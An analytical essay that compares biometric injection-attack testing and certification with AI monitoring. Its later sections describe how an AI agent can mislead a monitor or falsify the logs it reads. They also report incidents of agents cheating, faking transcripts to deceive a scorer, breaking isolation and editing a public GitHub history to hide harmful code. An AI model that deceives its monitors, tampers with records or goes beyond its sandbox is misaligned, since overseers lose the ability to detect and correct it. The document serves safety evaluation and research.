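The industry also uses the term IAD inconsistently. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* describes IAD as defending the pipeline and deepfake detection as defending the image. Allgrove holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks IAD differs from measures such as penetration testing, which targets the instrument, because IAD uses biometric data to spot injected data. The draft's definition covers both kinds of defence, so a buyer still has to ask a vendor which defences an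 "IAD product" contains.

### The injected face still has to look real

An attacker who gets past the camera still has to get past the rest of the system. Under the draft, an injected sample that impersonates a customer must look natural to any attack detection in place, pass the quality checks, and have features that match the customer's stored reference. Similarly, when an AI agent replaces a line in its log, the new line has to look like ordinary work to the judge.

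PAD can therefore serve as a second line of defence. CEN/TS 18099 explicitly allows a PAD system to count as a defence against injection, and Allgrove notes that some PAD products already include injection defences. PAD is probably more useful against an injected crude deepfake than against an injected genuine recording. Since CEN's specification leaves out presentation testing, an IAD certificate cannot replace a PAD certificate. ISO/IEC strongly recommend that complete products go through both tests.

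*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the few public figures on a defence against injection methods. The researchers work for Verigram, a company whose research covers remote face checks. Their detector requests changes to the camera's settings and measures the response, without analysing the picture. This works because virtual cameras tend to respond differently from physical ones. The data came from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks with virtual cameras.

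| Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The last row is less precise than it looks. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues set aside a fifth of the sessions for testing, which included about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of 560 is less than one attack. The 91.7% is therefore roughly the result when the detector misses no attacks in this particular test. They also report that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results.

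No bank could use the detector alone at the stricter settings. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest running it at a looser setting and leaving the missed attacks to later layers. If it misses 10% of attacks, and a PAD system behind it misses 20% of those, only 2% get through. But that figure holds only if the attacker doesn't learn. An attacker who discovers which virtual camera gets past the first layer and which deepfake gets past the second will combine them every time.

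False rejections also add up. If the PAD system turns away 2% of the genuine users who reach it, the two layers together reject 16.3%, more than the 15% maximum that the ISO/IEC draft recommends. The detector covers only virtual cameras, so other injection methods, such as overwriting the video on its way to the server, would need other defences.

### From the security target to the first break-in

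The test starts with a document called the security target, which sets out what the product protects, which threats the test will cover and which functions are meant to stop them. The developer may write it or help the laboratory write it. A developer could leave out the attacks that the product handles badly, so the laboratory must check before testing that the security target covers all existing threats, and must also try methods and instruments that the document does not list.

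The draft has three levels:

| | Basic | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument species | None | At least 10 | At least 15 |
| Injection methods | None | At least 2 | At least 3 |
| Effort | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory | 25 person-days | At least 30 person-days |
| Attacks the product must withstand | Up to 19 points | Up to 39 points | Any number of points |

Basic requires a statement of conformity with a list of technical requirements and involves no injection tests. At the other two levels, the working days have to cover the security target, the instruments, the tests and the report. At Substantial, that leaves less than two and a half days for each of ten species. The draft is also slightly inconsistent, because its main text sets a minimum of ten attack types at both Substantial and High, but the 15 species at High must include at least 15 attack types.

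The laboratory first tries to inject its simplest instrument, perhaps a plain photograph, using at least the required number of methods. If none works within the time allowed, the laboratory doesn't have to build the more elaborate instruments. A product with strong protection against injection methods can therefore pass without its deepfake detector being tested on a deepfake, and the certificate alone doesn't show whether it was.

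The laboratory can partly solve this problem by switching off an earlier defence, such as virtual camera detection, to study a later one. It must then add points to the attack's rating because a real attacker would not have that help.

An attack that gets through once counts as discovered. If the laboratory reproduces it at least once, it also counts as exploited, and the laboratory rates how much effort it took. The product fails if the rating falls within the range for its level. A product at the Substantial level can pass if the attack took more effort than that level covers, and the laboratory then treats the weakness as a residual risk.

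The laboratory must also run at least 300 genuine transactions. The measured rejection rate must correspond to the one in the security target, with 15% as the recommended maximum. A sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate. If the product rejects 45 of the 300 (15%), the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 19%, and the range is wider if volunteers make several transactions each.

### Why there is no attack error rate

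Under the draft, a product passes or fails an IAD test, and the only error rate reported is for genuine users. Unlike a PAD test, an IAD test does not produce an APCER.

A single success matters more with injection than with masks. With a mask, the outcome depends on the light, the angle and the wearer's skill, so a tester needs many attempts to separate a real weakness from luck. An injected file can be exactly the same each time. If it gets through twice, an attacker can expect it to get through again, so the bank is vulnerable even if nine other files failed. ISO/IEC similarly note that a laboratory does not need many injections or subjects to establish that an attack species works reproducibly.

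Average error rates would also be even more misleading than in PAD tests, because laboratories can generate thousands of weak variants of one deepfake with almost no effort. The IAD test in effect goes further than reporting the worst species, and reports only whether any attack within the level's range worked.

Carta calls this a deterministic approach, meant to "ensure" (his quotation marks) that the system has no vulnerability, though he adds that no system is invulnerable.

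However, a pass puts no upper limit on the miss rate, as 150 attempts without a miss would in a PAD test, because the draft doesn't fix the number of attempts for each attack type. If a random challenge lets one injection in 100 through, a laboratory that makes 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of missing the weakness. The verdict also depends heavily on the laboratory's skill, since a less capable team finds fewer attacks and passes more products.

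The verdict also does not distinguish an attack that worked twice in two attempts from one that worked twice in 200. The rating partly makes up for this because it accounts for the attacker's time and any limit on retries.

### Rating two attacks by effort

The rating method comes from security evaluations of smartcards. It has seven factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric data, and the degree of human scrutiny. The laboratory scores each factor once for discovery and once for exploitation, then adds up the points.

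For example, a quick attack and an expert attack both fooled a product and worked again when repeated. The quick attack needed a proficient person, meaning someone familiar with how such products behave. The expert attack needed a specialist and some restricted information, the kind a developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement.

| | Quick attack | Points | Expert attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
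| Time to discover | Under 3 days | 2 | Under 25 days | 6 |
| Time to repeat | Under 1 day | 3 | Under 1 day | 3 |
| Skill to discover | Proficient | 2 | Expert | 5 |
| Skill to repeat | Proficient | 2 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge to discover | Public | 0 | Restricted | 2 |
| All other factors | No difficulty | 0 | No difficulty | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | | 20 |

"No difficulty" means standard equipment, a product that is easy to buy, unlimited attempts, nobody watching, and a victim whose face is easy to find online.

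The draft labels totals of 0 to 9 "no rating", 10 to 19 Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Moderate/Substantial, and 40 or more High. The quick attack therefore gets "no rating", the label for the easiest attacks, and the expert attack is Enhanced Basic.

Either attack would make a product fail at both Substantial and High. A Basic product should also withstand the quick attack, but the expert attack is just above the range it should withstand. However, nobody runs injection tests at Basic, so a product open to both attacks could still have a Basic statement of conformity.

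Despite the detailed table, the exact score often doesn't affect the verdict. If the restricted information became public, the expert attack would drop from 20 points to 18 and from Enhanced Basic to Basic, but the product would still fail. At Substantial, only the boundary between 39 and 40 points affects the verdict. At High, every reproducible attack counts unless the laboratory marks some factor as "not practical", a rating reserved for attacks that only an intelligence agency or a similarly powerful organisation could carry out.

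Suppose a team needs more than 25 days to discover an attack (10 points) and just under a week to repeat it (6). Both phases require experts from several unrelated fields (13) and custom-made equipment (10), and discovery also requires restricted information (2). The total is 41 points, just above the 40-point boundary, so the product passes at Substantial. If better tools later let one expert do the work of several, the points for skill would fall from 13 to 9 and the total to 37, and the unchanged product would fail.

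iBeta sees this sensitivity as a strength. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post, its assistant director David Yambay argues that falling weights make the method "a little bit future proof". That is true of the method, which can absorb new technology without a rewrite. A certificate issued under last year's weights is less robust, and Allgrove likewise warns that the assurance from an IAD test fades and that laboratories need to repeat it regularly.

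Adding the points for the two phases can also overstate how hard an attack is. Of the expert attack's 20 points, 13 are for discovery, which only the first attacker has to do. Anyone who later gets the finished tool faces at most the 7 points for exploitation. ISO/IEC partly allow for this by assuming that the exploiting attacker inherits information and automatic tools from the discovery phase, but they still include the discovery points in the total. The scale also counts human working days, so it may not suit an AI attacker.

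### Certification in late 2026

In 2021, before any standard existed, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced a certification scheme for remote identity checks, known as PVID. The scheme requires penetration tests with presentation attacks, injected data and forged identity documents. According to Carta, ANSSI was the first agency to certify such services.

The strongest pressure for IAD certificates now comes from ETSI TS 119 461, the European telecommunications standards body's requirements for identity proofing by trust services, such as companies that issue electronic signatures with legal force across the EU. In 2025, Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification* reported that the document was on track to require High-level certification of both PAD and IAD from qualified providers. By July 2026, Biometric Update was describing injection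 testing and documented evidence as already mandatory under ETSI's document, and CEN/TS 18099 as the only specification in operation for showing resistance to injection.

The United States has no equivalent test standard. When NIST published its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, in 2025, there was no international standard for injection attacks. The FIDO Alliance has since added requirements for injection attack detection (IAD) to its certification of biometric components, according to Biometric Update. The UK is developing guidance on IAD tests for its digital identity framework.

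iBeta launched IAD testing against the European specification in June 2026, at levels up to High. Its Substantial tests include virtual webcams and emulated phones, while its High tests include deeper changes to a phone's operating system. Yambay says that iBeta doesn't mind which part of a product stops an attack, as long as something does. This suits a buyer of the whole product, but it makes the result less useful to a bank that wants to combine one vendor's injection defence with another vendor's face recognition.

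Yambay also recalls an upper limit of 49 points for a High test, whereas the ISO/IEC draft has none. The difference would matter to a vendor whose product was defeated by a 55-point attack, and the international standard will have to settle it.

The timetable for that standard runs to July 2027, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the proposal that started the project. iBeta also expects publication in 2027. In February 2026, Allgrove thought a mature standard was almost two years away, which would mean early 2028. That looks more realistic than the official timetable, because ISO/IEC still listed the document as a working draft in June 2026, with the comment period closed but the committee draft and the formal enquiry still to come.

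### Published results

Public results are scarce, and most come from vendors. Unissey, a French company that sells face verification, was the first to confirm compliance with CEN/TS 18099, in late 2024. In June 2025 it announced that CLR Labs had certified its product at the Substantial level, and it aimed to reach High in 2026. If CEN's boundaries match those in the ISO/IEC draft, Substantial means that the laboratory found no reproducible attack below 40 points. The announcement doesn't show how many attacks the laboratory tried or whether any above that boundary succeeded.

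The people involved are also closely connected. Carta directs CLR Labs and edited the specification the lab tests against. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues point out that the 2023 paper by Carta and colleagues describes virtual camera detection as one of the protective layers in Unissey's system. This overlap is common in a young field with few specialists and doesn't make the certificate wrong, but a result from a second laboratory would be stronger evidence than another certificate from CLR Labs.

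Failures are less likely to become public because, under the draft, the laboratory gives its report to the developer, who decides whether to publish it. A list of certified products therefore cannot show what share of products fail. The DHS tests of PAD gave buyers much more information because they covered many products under the same conditions and included the bad results.

Certificates from different laboratories may also rest on different attacks, since each laboratory chooses its own. Standards experts are discussing a minimum list of injection methods, which would give laboratories a common starting point. But developers can prepare for whatever is on a fixed list, so the draft's requirement to go beyond the attacks in the security target would still be necessary.

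Even a well-run IAD test covers only part of a remote identity check. The customer usually submits a picture of an identity document along with the face, and an attacker can inject a forged document in a similar way. CLR Labs raised this problem in a white paper reported in Biometric Update's *CLR Labs compares biometric spoof evaluations, urges attention to injection attacks*. France's PVID scheme tests for document fraud separately, but CEN/TS 18099 and the ISO/IEC draft cover only biometric data.

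## Deceiving an AI monitor's judgment

In a judgment attack, such as version A of the billing example, the judge misreads a faithful record, one that matches what the model did and reaches the judge unaltered. An evaluator who runs the test environment can confirm that a record was faithful by comparing what the judge read with what happened on the machine.

An accurate log can still contain an agent's lies. If the agent writes that it is making a backup while it steals customer records, the log will include that sentence word for word, and the monitor has to judge whether it is true.

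### Why a judge misreads a true record

The harm may be hard to recognise. Perhaps the judge in version A had no information about which servers belonged to the company. With a list of approved servers, it would have caught the theft from the same log. A deliberate bug in the billing code would be harder to catch, because it can look just like an honest programmer's mistake, and finding it takes skill as well as background knowledge.

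The agent's account of its actions can also mislead the judge. A judge that reads "backing up before I change the tests" may approve a command it would have questioned without that explanation. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

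The record may also be accurate but uninformative. Suppose the agent writes no reasoning, and the company's other agents often send files to the same outside server for legitimate reasons. The log would then contain nothing to distinguish the theft from ordinary work, so even an excellent judge could only guess.

An evaluator can tell these causes apart by having the same case judged again under different conditions. If the judge gets the case right once the evaluator removes the agent's comments, the comments misled it. If the judge is still wrong, but an expert who knows the company well gets the case right from the same log, the harm was hard to recognise. If the expert can only guess, the log was uninformative. The distinction matters to the developer because a better judge would help only in the first two cases.

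### Deceptive or merely opaque

An agent that omits its reasoning to avoid getting caught can produce the same log as one that omits it because the task was easy. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that broke the rules. But the model adjusts how much it writes at each step, so these gaps don't necessarily mean it was hiding its reasoning.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) avoids the problem by defining monitorability without reference to the system's intent, as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It includes plain mistakes among the things a monitor should detect. The biometric definition of a presentation attack does mention a goal, which is to interfere with the system, but a biometric laboratory never has to investigate that goal because its own staff carry out the attack,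 for example by holding up a mask.

AI evaluators can supply the intent in the same way, by instructing a model to hide something. Such a test measures whether the model can do it, but not how often it would do it unprompted.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests without any such instruction. The models had to hack a simulated computer environment to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set rules. AISI counted any action outside those rules as cheating. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, but AISI doesn't infer deceptive intent from that. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

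In some runs, a model wrote that a step might count as cheating and then took it anyway. This is fairly good evidence that the model knew the rule, but poor evidence that it was trying to deceive the judge, since the judge could read what it wrote.

Evaluators can also vary whether a model thinks someone is watching. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest research. The agents may only have been adopting a terser style, but this and other innocent explanations would be much less convincing if the agents also took harmful actions more often when they thought nobody was watching.

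A test of a monitor doesn't have to determine whether the agent was scheming or confused. The company loses its customer records either way, so an evaluator can count together all the cases where the monitor misjudges an accurate record of the agent's actions, and leave intent to a separate investigation of the model.

### Detection rates and false alarms

A judge that gives each run a suspicion score can miss harmful runs or flag harmless ones, the same two kinds of error that a PAD system makes. Its detection rate is the share of harmful runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones. Evaluators often fix the false-alarm rate and report the detection rate, much as NIST did with BPCER and APCER. For example, they might score 5,000 harmless runs, set the threshold so that 50 of them (1%) exceed it, and measure the share of harmful runs that exceed it.

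A good result on both measures can still produce a monitor that nobody can use. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge detects 95% of harmful runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The share of alarms that are real is 95 / (95 + 9,999), or 0.94%. A reviewer would have to open about 106 flagged runs, on average, to find one harmful one. At ten minutes each, reviewing every flagged run would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person. That person would probably stop reading carefully long before finishing.

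For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0095%. By the calculation used earlier for masks, proving that a judge's rate is that low would take about 32,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

A cheaper option is a second judge that reads only the flagged runs. If it has the same error rates as the first judge and its mistakes are independent, about 90 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half the alarms are real. That independence is doubtful, because two language models will often flag the same harmless runs. The second judge will therefore probably remove fewer false alarms than this.

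It also matters whether the rates apply to runs or single actions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per action, an agent that takes 200 actions per run would set off a false alarm in about 2% of its harmless runs.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, combines the two error rates into one number by multiplying the detection rate by the share of harmless runs that the judge correctly leaves alone. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores zero, which makes the measure useful for comparing models across many tests. But it is a bad guide to staffing a review team. The judge in the example scores 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05%. Another judge with 94% detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% scores slightly lower, at 93.99%, yet it would raise about 100 false alarms per million runs instead of 9,999.

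Detection rates depend on the attacks in the test, just as APCER depends on the species. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one judge's miss rate ranged from almost zero to nearly a quarter, depending on how well researchers had prepared the attacks.

### Estimating what the judge missed

When a model misbehaves on its own, nobody has a complete list of the harmful runs, so the evaluator has to estimate how many the judge missed. A laboratory doesn't have to estimate this for masks, because it knows which of its test subjects wore them.

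In the cheating study, the judge was a language model that read each run in full, including the reasoning, and labelled whole runs and single actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms. Staff then estimated its miss rate by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand.

Suppose reviewers find 80 cheating runs by hand and the judge flags 72 of them, for an estimated miss rate of 10%. If the judge flags 9% of all the runs in the study, and those flags are correct, the evaluator can divide by 0.9 to correct for the misses and estimate that 10% of all runs involve cheating. With only 80 examples, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 19%.

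The more serious weakness is that the list includes only cheating that people noticed. Suppose there were 100 cheating runs, and the reviewers overlooked 20 because the cheating was subtle. The judge will probably miss many of the same 20. If it flags 72 of the 80 labeled runs but only four of the other 20, its true miss rate is 24%, not the 10% measured on the labeled runs. Adding more examples of the kind that people notice would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

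For this reason, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. This is correct as long as false alarms are rare compared with real cheating. In the example with one harmful run in 10,000, the judge flagged about 100 times as many runs as were harmful, so its raw count would not have been a lower bound.

AISI also reviews the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated in them undetected. This review makes the published scores more trustworthy, but AISI would believe the same thing if a model's cheating had got past both the reviewers and the judge.

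### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Judges that read a model's reasoning rely on the model to keep writing down what matters. An accident at Google shows that training can undermine this even when no one alters the record.

During training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and it can sometimes earn them by a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing it. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a run in which a penalty meant for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore lose reward for mentioning a shortcut. The figures come from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026):

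| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without a mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem grew, although anyone judging by the suspicious words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. If 26% more signs means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. A judge that caught only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start.

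Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This comparison is the most convincing part of the evidence because, without it, long training alone might explain why the model was saying less.

The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. At the end, nearly two thirds of the shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning. Still, the experiment is a clear case of a faithful record becoming less useful, since every log would have contained exactly what the model wrote. The result doesn't require any wish to deceive, because training that penalises a habit tends to reduce it whether or not the model has a motive. Google cites the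 case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Even without such accidents, models may come to write down less of what a judge needs. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* with two indirect measures. The first was how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, since a model that does this well doesn't need to write its plans down. The second was controllability, or how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains. A model that does this well could leave the revealing parts out.

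Unwritten reasoning and controllability can both increase through ordinary development. Wang and colleagues found that unwritten reasoning improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture improve it further. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can increase controllability, as can training on other models' text. Wang and colleagues call the two measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

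draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and wants every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. That would be useful, because better text prediction is a basic aim of training a language model. Developers can avoid penalising the reasoning, as Google does, but they are unlikely to give up on better base models.

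In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that control fell quickly with more post-training and with longer reasoning. The November study partly reversed this when it found that post-training can also increase control. At least one model was already an exception in March. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than all current models, which nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet.

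AISI's tests of the newest models support the same conclusion. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December alongside a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model had reached only about six minutes. In another test, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble doing it consistently over tens of thousands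 of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions. It also found that when a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones did.

The jump from six minutes to 40 matters more for complicated schemes that a model once had to work out in writing than for simple ones. Copying customer records to an outside server takes so little planning that the billing agent could probably have done it without written reasoning years ago. The comparison is rough, because a model may be better at solving competition problems than at planning a theft, or the reverse.

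The developers' own results agree with AISI's. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which describes a fall in how much incriminating information the model's reasoning contains. The post also says that reading a model's reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now. AISI still considers monitoring as a whole useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

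### What helps the judge

A better judge helps when the record contains the evidence but the current judge fails to understand it. Baker and colleagues found that stronger judges detect more, and that judges do better when they read the reasoning than when they see only the actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the tests behind this result, which consisted of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, researchers changed the model's circumstances and checked whether its reasoning revealed the effect. In others, they checked whether a judge could tell which method the model had used, or whether its output had a particular property. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, so an operator may be able to improve detection by letting the model reason for longer, though each task would cost more.

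More informative signals help when the record is true but contains too little information. The main alternative to written reasoning is to read the model's internal activations, which exist whether or not the model writes anything. According to Taylor and colleagues, simple methods for doing this, called linear probes, are starting to appear in products, but more advanced methods are not yet mature enough to replace written reasoning. Developers can also train models to admit what they did, but the unreliable answers in AISI's cheating study suggest that this training still needs much improvement.

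The remaining approach is to train models so that their reasoning stays readable. Avoiding penalties on the reasoning is the minimum. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

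Information = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

If two outputs are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Reasoning that always shows which output will follow provides the full bit, and reasoning that allows a correct guess 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits. The training needs no examples of misbehaviour and no judge, so the model doesn't learn to please a particular judge.

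Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor. The method improved monitorability in all three. In models whose monitorability had not declined, the training made unsafe answers easier to predict. These results are promising, but reasoning can be informative without being complete. A monitor could predict the billing agent's closing note perfectly from its reasoning even if that reasoning omitted the reason for the copying command.

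An evaluator can test all of these defences on saved copies of runs, without a live log or an agent that could interfere with it. The results depend on how capable the judge is and how much the model reveals, not on whether the agent has permission to edit the company's log. Moving the log to a locked server would not have prevented the failure in version A.

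## Corrupting what an AI monitor receives

In version B of the billing example, the copying command disappeared before the judge read the log. A locked log server might well have prevented this. In a pipeline attack like this one, an attacker causes the judge to receive a different record from the one the input pipeline would otherwise have delivered, much as an injected video replaces the one the camera took.

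The baseline for what the judge read is what the pipeline would have delivered without interference, not everything the model did, because many pipelines shorten records by design, for example by dropping routine file listings. An evaluator can keep a protected copy of the record from the recording point, run it through a clean copy of the pipeline and compare the result with what the judge read. If the two differ, something interfered, but it could be a failing disk rather than an attacker. The check doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, but it fails if the attacker controls the recording point, since the protected record and the one the judge read then contain the same false entry.

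### What an attacker can do to a record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists four things an attacker can try after taking over the machine an agent runs on: editing log entries, deleting them, reordering them, and showing different versions of the log to different readers. An attacker can also replace an entry at the moment of recording, without touching the stored log.

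| Operation | In the billing example | Where it can happen | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The destination of the copying command becomes the company's backup server | Storage, transmission | Permission to write to the stored log, or control of a program that forwards it |
| Delete | The copying command disappears | Storage, filtering, transmission | Permission to delete entries or to change the filter's rules |
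| Reorder | A manager's approval of a later export moves ahead of the copying command | Storage, transmission | The same as for editing |
| Replace | The agent copies the records, but the log shows a routine test | Recording | Control of the program that runs or records commands |
| Show different versions | The judge gets a log without the command, while the engineers get the full one | Storage, transmission | Control of the system that hands the log to readers |

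These operations differ more in the access they require than in the skill. An agent with broad permissions on the machine that stores its log can edit the file with an ordinary command. To replace entries as they are written, it usually has to escape its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. Showing different versions of the log to different readers is the hardest to notice, because each version can be internally consistent and readers discover the problem only if they compare them.

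### Reward tampering and measurement tampering

Researchers studied falsified inputs before agents had reason to falsify logs. In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function scores the agent using the information the function receives about the world. The agent may score higher by interfering with the scoring than by doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function from tampering with its inputs.

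Their example is a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can visit a tile that changes how the reward function scores diamonds and rocks. In another, the agent can interfere with the observations that the function receives. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, also lists feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the people who train a learned reward function. The equivalents for a monitor are changing the monitor itself, influencing the people who train it and falsifying the record it receives, and only the last is a pipeline attack.

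Everitt and colleagues point out that anyone can query a reward function on any input, but the link between the world and that input is harder to query because it depends on the state of the world. Monitors have the same problem. An evaluator can run a judge on 10,000 saved logs in an afternoon, but can't tell from those logs whether an agent could have changed them. Everitt and colleagues still treat input tampering as one form of a wider problem, in which agents exploit a badly specified reward.

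Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied a narrower case. Here several measurements check the same outcome, and an AI system subverts them so that a failure looks like a success. A coding model might rig all the tests of its program, for instance. Each example in their four datasets has a description of what happened, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector doesn't get to see:

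| Dataset | What the measurements check | How all of them can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The shine, hardness and printed contents of a simulated vault | Code removes the diamond and rigs the checks |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find out about a fictional AI's profits | The AI plans to deceive the auditor |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text has three features | Unrelated rewriting rules produce similar features |
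| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | The program is wrong in a way the tests miss |

In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the true answer. The untrusted part also contains fake positives, where every measurement is positive but the true answer is negative. In the vault's training data, one in five of the untrusted examples with all-positive measurements was fake. The task is to rank real positives above fake ones without any true answers from the untrusted part.

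On the vault dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though the paper's text and its summary table differ on how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. On the stories, the best technique learned from cases where the measurements contradicted each other, but was still far from perfect. On function correctness, the most realistic dataset, no technique made much progress.

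Looking for contradictions applies well to monitors. If the billing agent deletes a command from one log but the company's network equipment separately records the transfer, the mismatch suggests tampering. Roger and colleagues' results are less applicable, because they planted the discrepancies by hand and their detectors always had an intact description of the actions, which a pipeline attack could also falsify.

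Later work has extended the idea to training. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines how training on human feedback can be exploited in a way that strengthens a model's bias. Its detector searches for the prompts that trigger the bias, and had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.56. For every 100 such prompts, it would find 56 and wrongly flag about 71 others. That may be accurate enough to choose which prompts a person should examine, but not to conclude that a model is free of the bias.

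### An edited history on GitHub

In July 2026, an agent edited a real record during the AISI evaluation that led to the institute's incident report. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

According to AISI, the worst of these were part of an attempt to get harmful code accepted by an open-source project on GitHub. The agent invented people who pressed the maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

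The agent edited a record that belonged to GitHub, not AISI. GitHub lets users edit much of what they post, so the agent probably didn't have to break into anything. It still altered evidence that people could use to decide whether to trust the code. AISI reports no tampering with its own logs and found no attempt to attack its systems. The incident is good evidence that a current model may rewrite a record that gets in its way, but it is no evidence that the model could have rewritten the record its own monitor relied on.

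The 19 actions are also poor evidence of how often this happens, because most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

### What METR could conclude from OpenAI's records

A second incident that month involved the developer's own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day visit to OpenAI by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

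The agents were working on a hacking benchmark, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Many therefore wanted to change the transcripts to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI had not set up this check.

Their success varied with the record:

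| Record | What the agents achieved | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Log files in the agents' own environments | They often edited or deleted them | This had no effect, because the transcripts came from a separate mechanism |
| New transcript entries | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified commands or results | Every case found was a small, obvious test |
| Existing transcript entries | Many attempts, with no success found | Success was possible but not observed |
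| The agents' message board | A few attempts to edit or delete messages, with no success found | Significant changes were unlikely but possible |

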